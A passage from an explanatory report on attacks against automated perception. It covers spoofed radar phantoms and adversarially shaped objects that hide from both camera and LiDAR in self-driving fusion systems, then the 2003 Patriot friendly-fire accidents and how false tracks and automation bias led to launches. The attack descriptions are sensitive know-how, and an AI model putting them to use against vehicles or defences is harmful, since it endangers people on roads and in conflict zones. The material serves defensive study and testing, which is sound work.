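The same geometry should help an attacker who forges radar returns from a car. In the earlier example, the attacker drives 60 metres ahead of the victim and creates a phantom at 40 metres. The phantom lies in the same direction as the attacker's own car, which the victim's camera detects. A fusion system that checks only whether both sensors detect a car in that direction would therefore not expose the phantom. It would also have to compare the car's apparent width in the image, 1.7 degrees, with the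 2.6 degrees that a car of the same width would span at 40 metres. Zhou and colleagues' general measure of degradation can't show whether RADIANT or CRN would detect this mismatch.

### Objects that neither sensor detects

The "either sensor" rule is the safest against missed objects, but it fails if an attacker hides the same object from both sensors. Cao and colleagues did this by changing an object's shape, which alters both its outline in the camera image and the positions of its LiDAR points.

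The researchers started with a computer model of a traffic cone, a bench or a toy car, and used a program that could move each point of the surface by up to 2 centimetres in each direction. At every step, the program calculated how the new shape would look to the camera and the LiDAR, then adjusted it to lower the confidence of both networks. The finished cone looked slightly dented. Random dents of similar size hid it in 8 per cent of scenes, while the computed dents hid it in all 100 scenes.

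Cao and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if both networks missed the object, so no rule for combining their outputs could have recovered the object. The success rate was at least 91 per cent for all three objects and four pairs of networks. This was a white-box attack, but shapes computed for one pair of networks also worked against the others about 75 per cent of the time. In a simulator, a car controlled by Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit an ordinary one.

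Those figures come from computer-generated data. The only physical test of both sensors together used a printed cone at less than a sixth of full size, a phone camera and a real LiDAR. Both networks missed the cone at 18 of 20 positions. A full-size test on a road produced LiDAR results but no camera results, because the team lost access to the vehicle. The LiDAR network detected a printed 75-centimetre block in 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary box.

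The attack did not cover radar. Cao and colleagues suggest filling the cone with granite or metal to make a collision more dangerous, but metal could also strengthen its radar echo. According to *Navigating Threats*, other researchers have shown that a single type of reflecting object, placed at chosen positions and angles, can hide a vehicle from camera, LiDAR and radar at once. Khan and colleagues describe such objects as wrapped in metal foil.

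These attacks hide real objects. It is harder to make a false object appear on several sensors. Khan and colleagues simulated this by pasting a pedestrian into a camera image and adding matching points to the LiDAR data. They reported that a fusion model detected the false pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74. But the model was PointPillars, which Hallyburton and colleagues list as a LiDAR-only network. If Khan's team used it in that form, the pasted image did not affect the result, and the experiment shows only that PointPillars can detect a pedestrian from false LiDAR points.

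### How much of this anyone has tested on a vehicle

Only 7 of the 48 studies in the April review attacked fusion, and some of those altered just one sensor. Fifteen included a real-world test, which can be as small as a printed patch in front of a camera. The review doesn't count whole-vehicle tests separately. So most of the evidence concerns single sensors or single networks on recorded data. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, also lists the fragility of fusion among the overlooked problems.

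Khan and colleagues give practical reasons for the gap. An attack on two sensors needs two synchronized sets of equipment, and carmakers rarely let outsiders examine their fusion software. None of the fusion experiments described here made a real car brake or fail to brake. A commercial vehicle might perform better or worse than the open-source systems.

### When a second sensor helps

A second sensor can expose a false object only if it measures something that the attacker's signal doesn't change. Radar and cameras are a good pair because a forged chirp doesn't appear in an image. A camera and a LiDAR both depend on light, so fog weakens both, and Cao and colleagues note that a laser aimed at a LiDAR can also affect a camera. The sensors should also overlap in what they measure. A single camera can confirm an object's direction but is a poor check on its distance, whereas radar measures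 distance and could expose a LiDAR ghost 7 metres behind a real car.

Both sensors must cover the place where the false object appears, with enough detail to recognise a car there. If a camera spreads 1,920 pixels over 60 degrees, a car 150 metres away is only about 22 pixels wide. A radar may detect the car more reliably at that distance, so if only the radar detects an object, that is weak evidence that the object is false.

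Carmakers add radar partly because it works in darkness, glare and fog, when a camera is least able to confirm what the radar detects. An attacker can wait for these conditions. The software therefore has to take into account how well each sensor is working at that moment, as well as whether it detects the object.

Zhou and colleagues propose a way to measure disagreement that takes this into account:

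e = |d_c − d_r| / (σ_c + σ_r),

where d_c and d_r are the distances from the camera and the radar, and σ_c and σ_r are their uncertainties. (Their version adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) Suppose the camera places the attacker's car at 60 metres and the radar places it at 40. If the uncertainties are 4.5 and 0.5 metres, e is 4, a clear conflict. If fog raises the camera's uncertainty to 19.5 metres, e falls to 1 and the difference could be an ordinary error.

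A large value doesn't show which sensor is wrong. To find out, Zhou and colleagues suggest predicting the current scene from earlier frames and comparing each sensor with the prediction. This method, like the frame comparison for LiDAR, would have trouble detecting a ghost that drifts slowly away from a real car, because the earlier frames would already contain part of the deception.

They haven't tested any of these proposals. A useful test would insert consistent false cars, including some in line with real ones, in both clear weather and fog. It would count both the false cars the rule accepts and the real objects it discards, because a rule can improve one number by making the other worse.

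## When a false track led to a launch: the Patriot accident of April 2003

On 2 April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down an American F/A-18 fighter near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Patriot crews believed they were facing an Iraqi ballistic missile. According to one later account, radar interference had caused their equipment to show a missile that didn't exist. Nobody had attacked the Patriot's radar, and its software followed written rules, so this was neither a spoofing attack nor the failure of a modern neural network.

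The accident is useful here because, unlike most of the experiments in earlier sections, it included the last stage of a deception, the decision to act.

### A false missile or a mislabelled jet?

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the investigation summary that US Central Command, which ran the war, released in December 2004. Two F/A-18s were returning to their aircraft carrier when a Patriot battery identified White's jet as a missile and notified the command centre for air defence. The centre then marked the jet's flight path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery also mistook the jet for a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the troops it was defending. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary doesn't explain how the operators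 mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives a different account. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years and took part in the laboratory's review of the accidents. He writes that there was no ballistic missile and that the system reported a false missile track, "later attributable to radar electromagnetic interference". But in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), he had described the F/A-18 itself as misclassified.

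The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, also writes that the Patriot classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. It adds that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the war's friendly-fire incidents. Its public summary doesn't mention interference, and its full report is secret. In each account, the system showed a missile and a Patriot hit the jet, but none establishes whether the radar had tracked the jet or produced a false track.

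The best explanation of how interference could create such a ghost comes from Theodore Postol, a professor at MIT. Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, considers two similar radars that illuminate the same aircraft in the same operating mode. The first radar receives its own echo and then an echo of the second radar's pulse. If it accepts both, it reports another object, farther away by

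(cΔt + ΔR)/2,

where Δt is the time difference between the two pulses and ΔR is the difference between their paths. In Postol's example, the second pulse arrives 0.1 milliseconds late, which puts the ghost 15 kilometres behind the aircraft.

The ghost appears in the same direction as the aircraft but farther away, which makes it seem higher and faster. If the aircraft is 10 kilometres from the radar and 6 kilometres up, the ghost is 25 kilometres away and 15 kilometres up. If the aircraft crosses the radar's line of sight at 260 metres a second, the ghost crosses it at 650 metres a second. A ballistic missile needs about that speed to travel 40 kilometres, ignoring air resistance. The ghost can also seem to descend while the aircraft flies level, because the line of sight tilts downwards as the aircraft moves away.

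Postol claims a close match between the ghost and a missile only for certain altitudes and distances between the radars. An aircraft flying straight away from the radar would produce a much slower ghost. His slides contain calculated trajectories, not recordings from the batteries, so they show that the mechanism is possible but not that it caused the accident. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a battery during the war, gives some support to the wider claim that Patriots displayed false missiles. In Military.com's *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), he recalled that some of the targets "didn't exist at all in time and space", while others were friendly aircraft.

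If White's jet produced the ghost in this way, the two accounts differ less than they seem to, because the false missile track began as a real echo from the jet. This is an inference that the published evidence can't confirm.

### An order to get ready

A Patriot in semi-automatic mode fires only when an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little risk of hitting a friendly aircraft. When the Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army advised against using this mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrived too quickly for crews to control every step.

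Ten days before White's death, a Patriot had shot down a British Tornado. According to Hawley, commanders then wanted a second look before each launch, so they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Three conditions now had to hold for a launch:

1. The battery was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles.
2. The software had classified a track as a ballistic missile.
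3. A launcher was at ready.

On 2 April, the first two conditions for a launch were already met when the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare the launchers, but the order met the third condition, and the first available launcher fired.

According to Central Command's summary, the command centre ordered the launch. The order Hawley quotes had the same effect as an order to fire, so investigators could have described it as one, but the two accounts differ on what the director intended.

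Hawley also explains how a missile launched at a false track could hit a jet. The Patriot's newer interceptor, the PAC-3, switches on its own radar seeker as it approaches its target's predicted position. In the accident, the seeker detected the F/A-18 there instead of a ballistic missile.

The crews had few ways to check the track. The second battery seemed to confirm it, but both batteries could have had the same false data if interference between radars was the cause. Agreement between two sensors is weak evidence when one cause can mislead both, as fog can with a camera and a LiDAR. The Defense Science Board found that the Patriot's links to other radars were poor and that a battery could be "very much alone". An electronic identity check would not have settled the matter either, because neither a ballistic missile nor a false return replies to one.

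Operators also had little time. According to an Army briefing slide that Postol reproduces, the actual total warning of a missile attack is 30 to 45 seconds. Operators can abort a Patriot missile in flight, and an Army board later decided that the director had enough evidence to abort this one. It recommended a reprimand, which Hawley considers unwarranted because the board judged with hindsight. Central Command's spokeswoman said in 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

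### The Tornado was real, but its label was wrong

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at 02:48 local time on 23 March when a Patriot missile destroyed it and killed both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the Patriot crew's display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, was coming directly towards them.

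Here the radar had detected a real object, a Tornado descending to land, but the software classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The criteria for such missiles were broad enough to include the Tornado because they covered many types from around the world, not just those that Iraq might have had.

The Patriot crew checked the track by sending an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a coded signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically. The Tornado's equipment didn't answer, most likely because its power supply had failed without triggering a warning in the cockpit. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, though a Tornado without a working IFF might not have answered that query either. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a relayed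 radio link to headquarters and no wider picture of the air traffic.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The British inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft. US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news report.

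Narrower criteria might have saved the Tornado because the radar data came from a real aircraft. They would not have helped in the April accident if the radar produced a false track with the height, speed and descent of a ballistic missile. Even the perfect classifier imagined in the first section would have labelled that track a missile. If the radar instead tracked White's jet correctly, both accidents were labelling errors, and better classification might have prevented them.

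### Why the crews trusted the warning

Two of the 11 Patriot engagements in the war hit friendly aircraft. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, counts three friendly-fire incidents among 12 engagements, including one in which a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot then destroyed the battery.

The Army had trained its operators to trust the software. The Defense Science Board considered such a design necessary against heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to this war, in which nine Iraqi missiles flew among some 41,000 coalition sorties. The board estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they made five million observations and the software mistook an aircraft for a missile only once in a million, there would be five false alarms alongside nine real ones, so more than a third of the alarms would be false.

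Trusting the system also had benefits. The Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. A crew that doubted every alarm might have let some of those missiles through.

Operators may not be ready to doubt the system when they should. After the war, General Michael Vane, head of the Army's air defence branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The laboratory found that operators relied too much on the automation, but attributed this mainly to decisions others had made years earlier. Training emphasised fixed drills over critical thinking, and the Army had shortened it after 1991. Hawley had warned about these problems in a 1992 paper. He concludes that a supervised system with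 a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

Ding traces the accidents further back, to how the Army bought software. The manufacturer, Raytheon, left most testing and evaluation until development was nearly complete, when it was too late to change the basic design. Exercises had already shown that the IFF equipment performed badly, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

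People can also misread correct data. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. The display had no indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. An engineer who had served on similar ships argued for one during development, but his managers rejected it, partly for lack of space on the screen. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Patriot with Aegis in a case study of how an organisation's policies and procedures influence trust in automation.

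### If the false track were deliberate

The accident involved no adversary, so we can only infer what a deliberate false track would change. Postol notes that the interference effect he describes resembles that of a repeater, and the CIA's PALLADIUM project had forged radar returns from moving aircraft forty years earlier. An attacker would still need a signal that the Patriot's radar would accept, usually sent from a transmitter in the direction of the false missile.

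Accidental interference depends on where the aircraft and radars happen to be, but an attacker could repeat a false track that had worked and choose when to use it. The best moment might be when friendly aircraft are flying home, because an interceptor fired at a nonexistent missile could lock onto one of them.

Repeated false tracks would also waste interceptors. If an adversary had added 90 false tracks to the nine real missiles of 2003, only one alarm in 11 would have been real. Crews that fired two interceptors at every alarm would have used 198, including 180 on false tracks.

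Crews might therefore stop firing, which could help the attacker more than a hit would. After White's death, the Air Force withdrew the Patriots' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. Crews needed permission for each launch, and for ballistic missiles there was often too little time to get it. Hawley writes that this effectively took the Patriot out of the war, and that luckily no more ballistic missiles came. Two accidents had led to this restriction, and an attacker who caused similar accidents and then launched real missiles might benefit from the same hesitation.

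A learned classifier would help against some false tracks. An unpowered missile high above the ground accelerates downwards at 9.8 metres per second squared, so its vertical speed changes by 49 metres per second over five seconds. A ghost created by interference follows the movements of an aircraft and would probably match that acceleration only briefly. A network or a fixed rule could use this difference to reject the ghost, but not to reject a false track for which an attacker had calculated a realistic missile trajectory.

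A network trained on data without ghosts might label one a missile, as it might a decoy. If every battery used the same network, a second battery's agreement would be even weaker evidence than in 2003. The attacker would also get feedback that a jammer usually lacks, because anyone nearby can see a Patriot launch.

### What rules and test programmes now require

After the accidents, the Army added a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator's explicit consent before a launch. It replaces the improvised standby arrangement and ensures that an order to get ready can't trigger a launch. It doesn't give the operator any new evidence about whether the track is real.

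The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, sets a broader standard. It requires realistic testing to show that such weapons work as expected against adversaries who adapt and use realistic countermeasures. It also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, and the Patriot's combination of automatic mode and standby was not readily understandable. The directive exempts some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks from its special senior-level review, and a Patriot in automatic mode might qualify.

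Ding cites a 1988 report by the US General Accounting Office on the testing of Aegis. Attacks came only from a predictable area, and other aircraft left it shortly beforehand, so crews could work out when and from where the next threat would come. This made the tests less realistic, because an adversary who forged tracks would not give crews such hints.

DARPA has sponsored two programmes that test AI against deliberate attack. GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), announced in 2019, produced a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches and public software for measuring how well learned models withstand attacks. These tools could help a developer test the camera detectors described earlier, but photographs of patches are little help in understanding false radar tracks.

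SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is closer to the Patriot problem. It aims to build a team that attacks AI-equipped military systems in realistic conditions, using physical, cyber and electronic warfare methods as well as adversarial examples. DARPA's description of the programme gives no success rates. A useful test of an air defence system would have to include the crew and count both false launches and real missiles the crew let through.

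The ARI policy paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the Pentagon should certify such systems before it awards a contract. It treats vulnerability to attack as a design problem that operators can't solve once a system is in service. Hawley's account of the Patriot supports this, although he also wants longer and better training. In 2017 he reported that the kinds of mistakes made in 2003 still occurred in tests of Patriot software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script.
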